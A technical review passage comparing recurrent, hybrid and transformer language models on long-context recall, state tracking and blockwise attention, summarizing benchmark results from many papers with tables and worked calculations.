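Part of the difficulty is reading the state precisely. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced how models find the right letter in a multiple-choice question. In the transformer Llama 3.1 8B, a "gather" head condenses each option into the last token of its line. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then compares these tokens and puts most of its weight on the one for the correct option.

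To measure how much depends on these heads, the researchers removed the later layers of Llama, leaving about 4 billion parameters. In the last two remaining layers, they kept one gather head and one aggregate head. This model scored 66% on the MMLU exam. Without either of the two heads, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing, while its average on knowledge tests stayed at 39%. The complete Llama depends less on any one head, since other heads can partly take over. It correctly looked up a value in a list of 20 pairs 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

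Recurrent models learn the same two steps but carry them out less precisely, because their heads also pick up neighbouring tokens. With a single aggregate head, the cut-down Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score. A Mamba-2 model needed two to keep 95%, and a model based on the first Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

In another experiment, Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, against Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. Restoring one attention head raised the MMLU score to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%. Replacing most other layers made little difference or did harm. The layers had never trained together, so the model was weaker than a normal Mamba-2 model would be. Still, the training directly rewarded the recurrent layer for reproducing what the aggregate heads did, and it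 failed to do so on questions far too short to fill its state. Linear attention's inability to concentrate on one item as sharply as softmax can is a more likely reason for this than limited memory or a lack of training incentive. It also helps explain why hybrids can manage with only a few attention layers.

In *ANCHOR*, William, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that how a model writes and reads its state can matter more than the state's size. They converted two pretrained transformers into models with attention over the last 512 tokens and a recurrent memory for everything earlier. The memory is a small neural network that the model keeps training as it reads. In the final version, one layer writes to a memory that several others share, and each reads it through its own learned transformation. The table compares this with LoLCATs, an earlier conversion method that keeps a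 separate state in every layer.

| Average accuracy on three recall tests | Recurrent state | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with full attention | None | 75.6% | 70.9% |
| 512-token window only | None | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| LoLCATs | 129 MB | 17.8% | 11.5% |
| ANCHOR, a memory in every layer | 201 MB | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ANCHOR, shared memory | 12.6 MB | 41.6% | 35.5% |

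ANCHOR recalls more than twice as much as LoLCATs with a tenth of the state, and giving every layer its own memory adds only two or three points. LoLCATs does worse than a model with no long-term memory, so a large state can hurt recall if the model uses it badly. However, the methods differ in update rules, memory placement and conversion training, so we can't tell which of these helped. ANCHOR's shared memory adds only two points to the plain window on Mistral, and both converted models remain far behind full attention.

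### Does the gap go away with more training?

The strongest evidence that it may not comes from much larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained 48 recurrent models and 16 transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, the recurrent ones on a trillion tokens each. Every model was trained with its two or three best learning rates, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the results.

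The test uses five sentences that give people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and the model has to name the first person's year. Without the extra text, every type of model got at least 99% right. With 500 tokens of extra text, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the recurrent models with 8 billion parameters scored 95% to 98% and the weakest small recurrent model scored 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, the large transformers stayed above 97%, but no large recurrent model scored above 68.2%. With 4,000 tokens, the best large recurrent model scored 50.2%, compared with 94.6% for one of the transformers.

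Limited memory can't be the reason for the recall gap. Each recurrent layer of the largest models has a state of about a million numbers, which is enough for about 29,000 pairs by Lindqvist and Orvieto's capacity law, and the test has only five. The delta rule gave no consistent advantage. The problem did not show up on standard benchmarks, where one version of Gated DeltaNet scored 67.9% and a transformer scored 67.1%. On the birth-year test with 2,000 tokens of background, the same Gated DeltaNet scored 68.2% and the transformer scored 98.2%.

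The same recurrent models did very well on simple needle tests, and some still found every needle in 8,000 tokens of text. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the needle, an artificial sentence about a magic number, stands out as worth remembering. A birth year does not stand out in an encyclopedia. So a recurrent model can hold an item over thousands of tokens, but has trouble selecting which ordinary facts to store for later. A transformer doesn't have to learn this selection because it keeps the whole text.

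Allen-Zhu concludes that models learn this skill much faster with attention than with recurrent layers, and doubts that longer training would let recurrent layers replace attention beyond a few thousand tokens. Ten times as much text or a better mix of data might still make them reliable up to about 4,000 tokens. This is an extrapolation, since no recurrent model in the study trained on more than a trillion tokens. Larger models did better, which gives some reason for optimism. With 2,000 tokens of background, the Gated DeltaNet version scored 48% at 1.3 billion parameters, 55% at 3 billion and 68% at 8 billion.

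Despite the apparent contradiction, this study agrees with Lindqvist and Orvieto on most points. Both find that the state has enough room and that ordinary training doesn't teach recurrent models to use it. Allen-Zhu kept the usual objective but used about 1,600 times as much training (parameters times tokens), on web text that included passages rewritten by language models. Lindqvist and Orvieto worked with tiny models and changed the training tasks. More of the same training can be inefficient while targeted training works well, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding retrieval examples to the training data from an early stage.

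The disagreement is about how much targeted practice can improve recurrent models' recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested their improved language models' recall only up to about 8,000 tokens. A transformer given the same practice stayed ahead, which fits the view that recurrent models learn recall more slowly. Settling this would require giving an 8-billion-parameter recurrent model the same kind of practice and repeating the birth-year test.

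### How much does it help to know the question?

If recurrent models have trouble choosing what to keep, telling them in advance what they will need should help. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) studies this with the problem of finding the number that two lists have in common. A model that reads in order has to remember the first list while it reads the second, so it needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. Similarly, a question is shorter than the document it asks about, so putting the question first should reduce the memory needed.

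In experiments with lists of up to 1,024 numbers, recurrent models were indeed more accurate when the shorter list came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states. In theory, showing the input twice has a similar benefit. On the second reading, the model has already processed both lists, so some recurrent designs need only enough memory for the shorter one, regardless of their order.

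For real documents, Arora and colleagues repeated the whole prompt, so that the model read the document and then the question, twice. They report an average gain of 11.0 points for 16 recurrent models on six tasks. However, two of the 16 are transformers, which gained 9.3 points, while the 14 recurrent models gained 11.3. The models with 1.3 billion parameters allow a fairer comparison, because each group had the same training data. Based is a linear-attention model with a large state.

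| Average accuracy on six tasks | Training tokens | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 billion | 42.5% | 51.1% | 8.6 |
| Mamba | 10 billion | 25.1% | 38.2% | 13.1 |
| Based | 10 billion | 31.8% | 44.2% | 12.4 |
| Transformer | 50 billion | 47.8% | 57.8% | 10.0 |
| Mamba | 50 billion | 34.7% | 46.5% | 11.8 |
| Based | 50 billion | 40.3% | 51.8% | 11.5 |

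Most of the gain from repeating the prompt has nothing to do with limited memory, since the transformer keeps the whole document and benefits almost as much. When both kinds of model get the prompt twice, the gap shrinks by only 14% to 36%. The order of document and question therefore seems to cause a fairly small part of the gap in models with ordinary training. However, those models were not trained to use a second reading, and in Jelassi and colleagues' string task, Mamba gained a lot from an early cue that it had been trained with.

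Arora and colleagues came closer to the transformer's recall by building the second reading into the architecture. Their JRT-RNN reads the first 1,024 tokens in both directions, so what later layers store can depend on the question. During decoding, its state is the same size as that of Based. With 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, it averaged 49.5% on the recall tasks, against 42.6% for Based and 51.4% for the transformer. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because JRT-RNN also had an additional training objective and read some of the shorter documents twice. On 2,000-token documents, which are longer than the part it reads in both directions, it extracted 55.2% of the facts in the FDA task, against 36.1% for Based and 79.7% for the transformer.

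## Do recurrent models do better when the whole text matters?

In theory, some recurrent designs can follow a situation through a long series of changes, a holistic task that transformers can't do. There is little evidence so far that this ability helps them understand long texts. In one experiment, several recurrent models answered questions about long documents better when they used only a small piece of the text.

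### Why a running summary might be enough

There is a simple argument that recurrent models suit holistic tasks. When a model counts the spam messages in a long list, every message matters, but each adds at most one to the count, and the model can then discard it. A count between 0 and n takes log₂(n + 1) bits, so 20 bits are enough for a million messages. If the model instead has to identify whether any given message was spam, it needs one bit per message, or a million bits.

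*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) combines finding a detail and tracking a property of the whole text in one task. The model reads a string of n bits, then a position, and must output the bit at that position, flipped if the string has an odd number of ones. Tracking whether the number of ones is odd or even takes one bit of memory. But because the position comes after the string, a purely recurrent model needs a state of at least n − 1 bits, however long it reasons afterwards.

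Counting takes this little memory only if the model is told what to count before it reads the text. In a benchmark like Oolong, a question can concern any user, date or label, so the model would need a separate tally for each combination. With 100 users, 50 dates and 10 labels, that makes 50,000 tallies. A million-token text holds only about 16,000 short messages, so the model might as well store the messages.

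Summarizing a novel falls between counting and lookup in how much the model has to remember, which is much more than a tally but much less than the whole text. The model can drop most sentences soon after reading them, but it can't always tell which ones. A locked drawer in chapter 2 may never matter again, or it may contain a will that becomes important in chapter 30. The state therefore has to hold the characters, their relationships and every loose end that could matter later, and the amount of this information grows with the number of characters and subplots.

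A real recurrent layer can get even a simple tally wrong. If the layer's decay factor is 0.999, the count levels off at 1,000 even when every token is an item to count, because at that point each step removes as much as the new item adds. A count stored in one half-precision number, a common 16-bit format, gets stuck at 2,048 because the format can't represent 2,049. So 20 bits of storage don't guarantee a correct count to a million, though a trained model may find ways around both problems.

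### Following the ball under the cups

Some tasks have a short answer that depends on the order of events. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, so the ball moves to position 2, then 3, then back to 1. Missing a swap or changing the order can change the answer. The first two swaps put the ball in position 3, but in reverse order they would put it in position 2.

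This is called state tracking, and it also comes up in code. If a program sets a, b and c to 1, 2 and 3, then swaps a with c and then b with c, a, b and c end up as 3, 1 and 2. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives other examples, such as tracking chess pieces through a list of moves or who has which coin in a story.

A model that reads in order only has to remember the current arrangement. A transformer layer processes all the swaps at once, so it has to combine them differently. For example, one layer could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, the next could merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 layers for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so some sequences will be too long for it.

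Transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve for inputs of any length. Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits get deeper as the input grows. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists widely believe, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through swap sequences of every length in a single pass. The proof requires at least five objects, so it doesn't cover the three cups.

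This result concerns unlimited lengths, as does the proof that a fixed state must fail at some length. A few dozen layers could in principle handle millions of swaps by using the merging method, so if a large transformer fails after a hundred, it probably hasn't learned a suitable method.

### Only some recurrent designs have the advantage

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that S4 and Mamba, although recurrent, have the same limit as transformers in state tracking. Mamba's decay multiplies each number in the state separately, and the order of these multiplications doesn't change the result. This makes the computation easy to do in parallel, but unlike a series of swaps, where order matters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* that the limit remains even with much more precise numbers. In experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba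 with a fixed number of layers did not learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. An older kind of recurrent network, which is harder to train in parallel, learned to do this with one layer.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2025) traces the problem to the sign of these factors. In the simplest case, the model has to say whether a light switch has been pressed an odd or even number of times. A state h can track this with the rule h ← 1 − h, which alternates between 1 and 0. The rule multiplies the old state by −1, but Mamba, gated linear attention and DeltaNet normally allow only factors between 0 and 1. With such factors, repeated presses push the state steadily in one direction until rounding makes odd and even counts indistinguishable.

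In the delta rule, the factor depends on β, the number that sets how much the layer overwrites. The rule multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, which scales whatever lies along the key k by 1 − β. This scaling factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and it becomes negative when β is above 1. Suppose the state contains the numbers 3 and 7, and the key is (1, −1)/√2:

$$\beta=1:\;\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\beta=2:\;\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

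With β = 1, the layer replaces both numbers with their average, which erases the difference between them, while with β = 2 it swaps them. Letting β go up to 2 allows DeltaNet to follow objects through swaps with almost no extra computation. Negative factors help Mamba less. They let it handle the light switch, but it still can't keep a count that starts over after every third item. Grazzi and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters this way. Training was stable, and the models predicted general text about as well as the originals.

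Olmo Hybrid uses this extension. In the model's paper, Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs that required them to follow swapped variables, look up an entry in a list, or combine the two by following swapped positions and then looking up the entry at one of them. The table shows the results with 128 swaps, 128 list entries, or both.

| Accuracy | Following swaps | Looking up an entry | Both combined |
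|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Transformer | Low | Nearly 100% | Well below the hybrid |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | Nearly 100% | 68% | Well below the hybrid |
| Gated DeltaNet, positive only | 22% | 67% | Well below the hybrid |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues | Nearly 100% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Hybrid, positive only | 36% | 100% | 57% |

Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model was barely better than chance at tracking swaps. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 don't use the extension to negative eigenvalues, so some of the best-known hybrids lack the ability that most clearly sets recurrent layers apart in theory. The restriction may matter less in ordinary text, where one event usually takes several tokens. Steifer shows that a Gated DeltaNet head with only positive eigenvalues can track whether the number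 of 1s in a sequence is odd or even if each bit takes up two tokens and the model has access to each token's position within the pair.

### Which words a hybrid predicts better

Ordinary text rarely contains long series of swaps, so better state tracking may not help with it. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for a benefit by comparing Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size with closely matched training. They measured both models' loss on every token in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

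The hybrid's loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words, such as nouns and verbs, so it gave the right word about 4% more probability. On function words, such as "of" and "the", its loss was only 0.024 nats lower. The gain was still larger on content words after Li and Merrill controlled for difficulty and word frequency, so the greater room for improvement on harder words doesn't seem to explain the difference. On repeated phrases, which a model can copy from earlier in the text, the gain nearly disappeared as the phrases got longer.

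Li and Merrill also wrote artificial texts in which the model needed information that appeared 32 to 1,024 tokens earlier. The hybrid was better at recalling which of two people or things had a certain attribute, a task on which the transformer sometimes did worse than chance. The hybrid was also generally better at choosing "he" or "she" for a person introduced by role. The transformer was better at predicting the right closing bracket at every distance. In natural text, the hybrid's gain was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones.

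These results fit Li and Merrill's hypothesis that recurrent layers keep track of the situation a text describes while attention looks up exact words. The results from their larger models don't isolate the effect of recurrence, because a quarter of the hybrid's layers use attention. Where the hybrid has recurrent layers, the model it was compared with has attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens rather than full attention. This limit can't explain the results on the artificial texts, however, because the relevant information was always well within it.

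A smaller comparison, of models with about a billion parameters, does include a purely recurrent model and provides the best support for the belief. By the end of training, the recurrent model had about the same average loss as the transformer. It was better at predicting content words that didn't complete a repeated phrase, although the hybrid was better still. On repeated five-token phrases, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of both other models. But the next word usually depends mostly on nearby text, so a model can predict it well without a good understanding of the whole text.

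### Eleven million tokens of novels

*In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) introduced BABILong and used it to test the Recurrent Memory Transformer on much longer texts. This model reads the text in segments of 512 tokens. It uses ordinary attention within each segment and passes only a memory of 16 vectors to the next, rewriting that memory each time.

Kuratov and colleagues trained a version based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on texts of up to about 16K tokens. It did much better than GPT-4 on texts within GPT-4's 128K window, and it still outperformed GPT-4 with RAG at 1M and 10M tokens. In the longest test, of 11M tokens, the model rewrote its memory more than 21,000 times. The researchers found that the memory changed mainly when a relevant fact appeared and otherwise stayed nearly the same.

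This shows that a recurrent memory can last for millions of tokens when the model has learned what to keep. But the model learned this from 10,000 training examples for each task, so it had been trained on the same kinds of questions it was tested on, while GPT-4 had no such training. The model had to keep track of people and objects from sentences like "Mary travelled to the office", which is a form of state tracking. But it could ignore nearly all of the text, as in every BABILong task. The five tasks in the main results needed only one to three facts each and didn't include BABILong's counting task.

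The version that did best on very long texts also kept all its earlier memories and searched them with attention. Its memory grew by 16 vectors per segment, so it was no longer a recurrent model with a fixed-size state.

### When reading less works better

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, found that recurrent models did better when most of the text was taken away, which should have hurt them if they had built up a useful picture of the whole text. They cut each text into chunks of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and gave the model each chunk separately with the question. In most tasks, the model then answered from a single chunk, the one for which it was most certain about the first token of its answer. For questions about documents, most models could also reply that a chunk didn't contain the answer, which ruled that chunk out.

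This raised the average LongBench score by 14% for Falcon3-Mamba, 28% for Falcon-Mamba, 50% for RecurrentGemma and 51% for RWKV-6, compared with reading the whole text. The table shows Falcon-Mamba's scores on HotPotQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one document.

| HotPotQA score by text length (tokens) | Up to 4K | 4K to 8K | Over 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 36.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
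| One chunk, chosen at random | 35.5 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| One chunk, chosen by certainty | 39.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 |

For texts over 8K tokens, even a random chunk gave better results than the whole text, although the question was supposed to require several parts. The model's state was thus less useful after it had read everything, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that recurrent models are good at combining information across a text.

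Part of the effect may come from Falcon-Mamba's training, which only included texts of up to 8K tokens. But Falcon3-Mamba, which was trained on texts of up to 32K, had a similar problem. For texts over 8K, its average on four sets of document questions rose from 26.1 to 35.6 when it used a single chunk. On the harder LongBench v2, it scored 30.2% with chunks and 24.0% with whole texts of up to 150K tokens, which is no better than guessing among four options.

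Ben-Kish and colleagues blame memory overflow. In a test with only 1,200 tokens, Falcon-Mamba recalled just over 80% of the facts when there were few of them, but only a handful when there were well over a hundred. If Lindqvist and Orvieto's capacity law applies to this model, however, each layer has room for about 2,000 pairs, more than the test needed, so it is more likely that the model hasn't learned to use its memory well.

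The experiment is weaker evidence about tasks that require understanding the whole text, because most LongBench questions depend on a few passages. The researchers also chose the chunk size that scored best on the test, which inflates the method's results somewhat, although most scores changed little with chunk size. The models also don't use the delta rule, the recurrent design with the strongest theoretical support.

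Summarization is the most relevant exception to the single-chunk rule. Ben-Kish and colleagues had the model summarize every chunk and then joined the results, because this scored better. The summaries needed more than one part of the text, but the model didn't have to carry anything from one part to the next. This is a divide-and-conquer method, which recurrent models supposedly don't need and which Yang considers doubtful for holistic tasks.

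### Few direct tests of counting and summarization

Few results exist for purely recurrent models on tasks that depend on the whole text, and most of them are weak evidence about architecture. Mamba-2 scored slightly below a matched transformer on RULER's word-counting tasks, and both the hybrid and the comparable transformer scored close to chance on *Marathon*'s ordering and calculation tasks.

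*Gated Slot Attention-2* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent summarization scores for ten recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters. On LongBench, they scored between 4.7 and 10.0 for government reports and between 7.2 and 12.1 for groups of news articles. A transformer of similar size scored 4.5 for the reports and 10.4 for the news articles. Most of the recurrent models did better than the transformer, but all the scores are far below those of the larger models in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The 1.3-billion-parameter models had trained on texts of only 4K tokens, which particularly disadvantages the transformer on longer texts. Because LongBench grades wording, small differences between poor summaries also mean little.

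A better test would compare a purely recurrent model with a full-attention transformer of the same size on Oolong or a similar counting benchmark. Both would be trained on the same data, with texts as long as those in the test. The test should also include a delta-rule model with negative eigenvalues, and put the question before the text in one condition and after it in another. If keeping a running summary is an advantage, the recurrent model should do better than the transformer on long texts when the question comes first. If it does worse even then, the reason can't be that its memory is too small to keep what an unexpected question might need.

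## Does splitting attention into blocks change the answer?

Exact blockwise attention gives the same result as full attention, but isolating the blocks from each other can change the answer. Yang's claim suggests that this should mainly hurt tasks that require understanding the whole text, but the measured losses seem to depend more on whether the model needs one block to understand another.

### Computing the softmax one block at a time

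For one query, full attention needs the sum of the exponentials of all the scores and the sum of the values multiplied by those exponentials. A layer can build up both sums block by block. Exponentials get very large, though, and a score of 89 already gives a number too big for the usual 32-bit format. Layers therefore subtract the highest score from all the scores first, which leaves the weights unchanged because both sums are scaled by the same factor. But a layer that works in blocks can't determine the highest score until it has processed the last block.

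The solution is to use the highest score so far and correct for it later. The layer keeps that score m, the sum ℓ of the exponentials relative to m, and the weighted total a of the values. When a new block arrives with its own m_B, ℓ_B and a_B, the layer rescales both sides to the higher of the two maximums and adds them:

$$m'=\max(m,m_B),\qquad \ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+e^{m_B-m'}\ell_B,\qquad a'=e^{m-m'}a+e^{m_B-m'}a_B$$

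After the last block, the output is a/ℓ. Suppose the first block has the scores 1 and 2 with the values 10 and 20, and the second has the scores 3 and 0 with the values 30 and 40:

| | Highest score | Sum ℓ | Weighted total a | Output a/ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | 3.679 + 20 = 23.679 | 17.31 |
| Block 2 | 3 | 1 + 0.050 = 1.050 | 30 + 1.991 = 31.991 | 30.47 |
| Both, merged | 3 | 0.368 × 1.368 + 1.050 = 1.553 | 0.368 × 23.679 + 31.991 = 40.702 | 26.21 |
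| All four scores at once | 3 | 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 + 0.050 = 1.553 | 1.353 + 7.358 + 30 + 1.991 = 40.702 | 26.21 |

The merged result matches the single pass, apart from rounding in the last digits. A plain average of the two block outputs would give 23.89, which is wrong because block 2 has about two thirds of the total weight. The blocks can also be processed in any order.

### From one chip to a ring of devices

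FlashAttention, a widely used program from 2022, applies this method on a single graphics chip, so the chip never has to store the full table of scores. The Blockwise Parallel Transformer (2023) also runs the feed-forward network block by block. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) reports that this cuts a layer's peak working memory to a quarter. For a text of 1M tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it falls from 32 GiB to 8 GiB.

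Ring Attention spreads the text over several devices. Each device holds the queries, keys and values of one block and passes keys and values on to its neighbour. With four devices, device 3 starts with the keys and values of block 3, then receives those of block 2, block 1 and block 4. It adds blocks 3, 2 and 1 to its running totals but masks block 4, which comes later in the text. While device 3 works on one block's keys and values, it sends them to device 4 and receives the next block's from device 2.

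The transfers add no time if the computation takes longer than they do. Computation grows with the square of the block length, while transfer grows only in proportion to it, so any block above a certain size meets this condition. For NVIDIA's A100 chips, the minimum block length is about 1,000 tokens with a fast connection and about 25,000 with a slower one.

Liu and colleagues measured the longest text each method allowed when training a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 A100 chips. An ordinary implementation managed 4K tokens, memory-efficient attention 64K, and the Blockwise Parallel Transformer 128K. Ring Attention reached about 4M, which is longer than the Blockwise Parallel Transformer's limit by a factor of 32, the number of chips.

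Yang cites this paper for "blockwise parallel attention". Liu and colleagues tested their long-context language model on finding a number in a long document, but not on any task that requires understanding the whole text. However, they state that Ring Attention works "without resorting to approximations", and the derivation above confirms this, so Yang's doubt doesn't apply to Ring Attention.

### Who can see whom when blocks are isolated

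Most isolated-block designs merge the blocks with an ordinary softmax when the model reads the question. They differ from full attention in the keys and values they use. In the first layer, these depend only on the token and its position. In every later layer, they also depend on earlier text, but with isolated blocks this includes only text from the token's own block.

The simplest version is by Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*. They cut the text into windows. Each token in a window attends only to earlier tokens in that window, while the question and the answer attend to all the windows. Every window uses the same position codes, so a model trained on short texts gets no unfamiliar codes, and the method needs no further training. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the model can't distinguish the order of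 the windows.

*Star Attention* (Acharya, Jia and Ginsburg, 2024) places a copy of the first block, called the anchor block, in front of every other block, so tokens can attend to the beginning of the text as well as their own block. The devices don't exchange blocks while they encode the text, and they discard the copies' keys and values afterwards. When the question arrives, each device computes attention over its own part and sends the output and the sum of exponentials to one device, which merges them with the rule derived above.

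Yang's other example, "parallel decoding", comes from *FocusLLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The model attaches the most recent text, by default 512 tokens, to every chunk of the older text, then condenses each chunk into a single extra token. It produces the answer from the recent text and these extra tokens. A question at the end of the text can thus influence what the model extracts from each chunk, but the model keeps very little of each chunk. The method saves memory, but generation took slightly longer than with full attention.

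Two other designs are meant for RAG, where the same passages come up repeatedly. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) and *APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) encode each passage once and store its keys and values. For a 32K-token prompt with stored passages and a 50-token question, Block-Attention produced the first token in 45 milliseconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for full attention.

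The table compares the designs for a text of n tokens in blocks of b tokens. Full attention takes n²/2 comparisons.

| Design | What a token in a block can read | What the question can read | Comparisons in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Context Windows | Its own block | Every token of every block | nb/2 |
| Star Attention | Its own block and the first block | Every token of every block | About 2nb |
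| FocusLLM | Its own block | The recent text and one token per block | nb/2, plus the recent text again for every block |
| Block-Attention | Its own block | Every token of every block | nb/2, or none for stored blocks |
| APE | Its own block and a short shared opening | Every token of every block | nb/2, or none for stored blocks |

Star Attention usually splits the text into blocks a quarter of its length and processes the anchor block again with each later block. At that setting, it makes only about a fifth fewer comparisons than full attention. It was still 2.7 times as fast as Ring Attention with Llama 3.1 8B at 128K tokens, probably because the devices don't have to exchange blocks. With 1M tokens in blocks of 32K, it makes about an eighth as many comparisons as full attention.

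### What should go wrong

Suppose one block ends with "Dr Osei moved to Lagos in 1998" and the next begins with "She opened a clinic there two years later". With full attention, the vectors for "She" and "there" can include information from "Dr Osei" and "Lagos". If the blocks are isolated, the vectors in the second block can't identify the woman or the city. The model can still combine the facts when it processes the question, because the question's tokens attend to both blocks. But if other blocks mention other women who moved to other cities, the model has little information about which woman opened the clinic, or where.

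Running totals can fail in a similar way. Suppose a shop has 40 boxes in the first block, sells 10 in the second, and doubles its remaining stock in the third. It ends up with 60 boxes, but it would have 70 if it had doubled its stock before the sale. A model with parallel windows has no information about the order of the blocks, so it has no basis for choosing between 60 and 70.

By contrast, if three blocks contain 4, 7 and 2 dice rolls, the model can count each block separately and add up the results in any order. So isolating the blocks should do little harm to simple counting, and less than it does to chaining two facts, even though counting is a holistic task and finding two facts is a retrieval task.

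### Linked facts and independent facts

Ratner and colleagues' results fit this prediction well. They gave models ten paragraphs for each HotpotQA question, two of them relevant, either in one sequence or in five windows of two paragraphs each.

| Exactly correct answers (%) | 7.5B model, one sequence | 7.5B model, windows | 17B model, one sequence | 17B model, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison questions | 15.3 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 28.7 |
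| Bridge questions | 21.6 | 16.5 | 27.1 | 24.0 |

Comparison and bridge questions both require two facts, but only a bridge question requires the model to use one fact to interpret the other. A comparison question might ask whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, and the model can take one number from each player's paragraph and compare them. A bridge question might ask when the singer of Radiohead was born. The model needs the fact that Thom Yorke is the singer to identify a paragraph about his birth as relevant.

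The same paper reports large gains when the windows contain worked examples for a classification task, since three windows hold three times as many examples. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, 2023) got about the same results by running the model on each window separately and taking a weighted vote. The gains therefore don't show that the model combined information across windows. When the number of examples stayed the same, splitting them across windows made step-by-step reasoning worse. With 18 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA fell from 20.3% with one window to 18.3% with three.

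FocusLLM's results seem to fit Yang's view but give it little support. FocusLLM raised the original model's score for finding a pass key in a very long text from 5% to 96%, while the average on three summarization tasks rose only from 24.7 to 24.9. But the original model could read only 4K tokens, so it missed most of the text, and the comparison mainly shows that a model must read the part containing the pass key to find it. LongBench scores summaries by their wording, so those scores are weak evidence either way. LongChat, a full-attention model trained on longer texts, averaged 26.8 on the same summarization tasks, though its training also differed in other ways.

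### Star Attention on retrieval, chains and counts

Star Attention offers a better test because Acharya and colleagues applied it to existing models and compared each one with itself under full attention. The loss on RULER depends mainly on the size of the blocks relative to the text:

| Model | Text (tokens) | Block (tokens) | Full attention (%) | Change with Star Attention (points) | Speed-up |
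|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 76.3 | −1.9 | 2.7× |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64K | 16K | 88.5 | −1.4 | 4.7× |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 16K | 65.3 | −7.5 | 8.7× |
| Llama 3 8B, 1M-token version | 128K | 32K | 77.4 | +1.0 | 2.7× |
| Llama 3 8B, 1M-token version | 512K | 32K | 69.3 | −6.7 | 16.2× |
| Llama 3 8B, 1M-token version | 1M | 32K | 63.7 | −5.3 | 16.9× |

The paper's headline figure, that the method preserves 97% to 100% of accuracy, holds when each block is a quarter of the text. When the blocks are an eighth or a sixteenth of the text (third and fifth rows), the models keep only about 90%.

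The effect differed by task type, which the average does not show. With Llama 3.1 8B and quarter-size blocks, Star Attention scored close to full attention on needle tasks and question answering. It did worse on variable tracking at most lengths, as one would expect, since the task can require linking X2 = X1 in one block to X3 = X2 in another. But it did considerably better than full attention on the word-counting tasks. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to the two-stage process, in which the model first gathers information within each block and then combines it when it reads the question.

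This result fits poorly with Yang's claim. Isolating the blocks improved scores on the most holistic tasks in RULER but lowered them on a task that depends on a handful of short lines. The gain may reflect a small model's weakness on long lists more than a real advantage of blocks, and word counts are the easiest kind of total to split. There are no comparable results for tasks where order matters, such as following stock levels through a year of sales and deliveries.

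The same model's scores on ∞BENCH don't support a simple split between retrieval and holistic tasks either:

| Score | Full attention | Star Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a novel | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Questions about a novel | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Finding a particular number in a long list, such as the largest | 24.3 | 26.3 |
| Finding a pass key | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Looking up a value by its key | 60.0 | 45.8 |

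The largest loss is on a pure retrieval task, which requires looking up one of many similar entries. Performance on summarizing novels is unchanged, but the novels average more than 170K tokens and the model's limit is 128K, so neither version could have processed every novel in full.

### Losses that don't come from missing context

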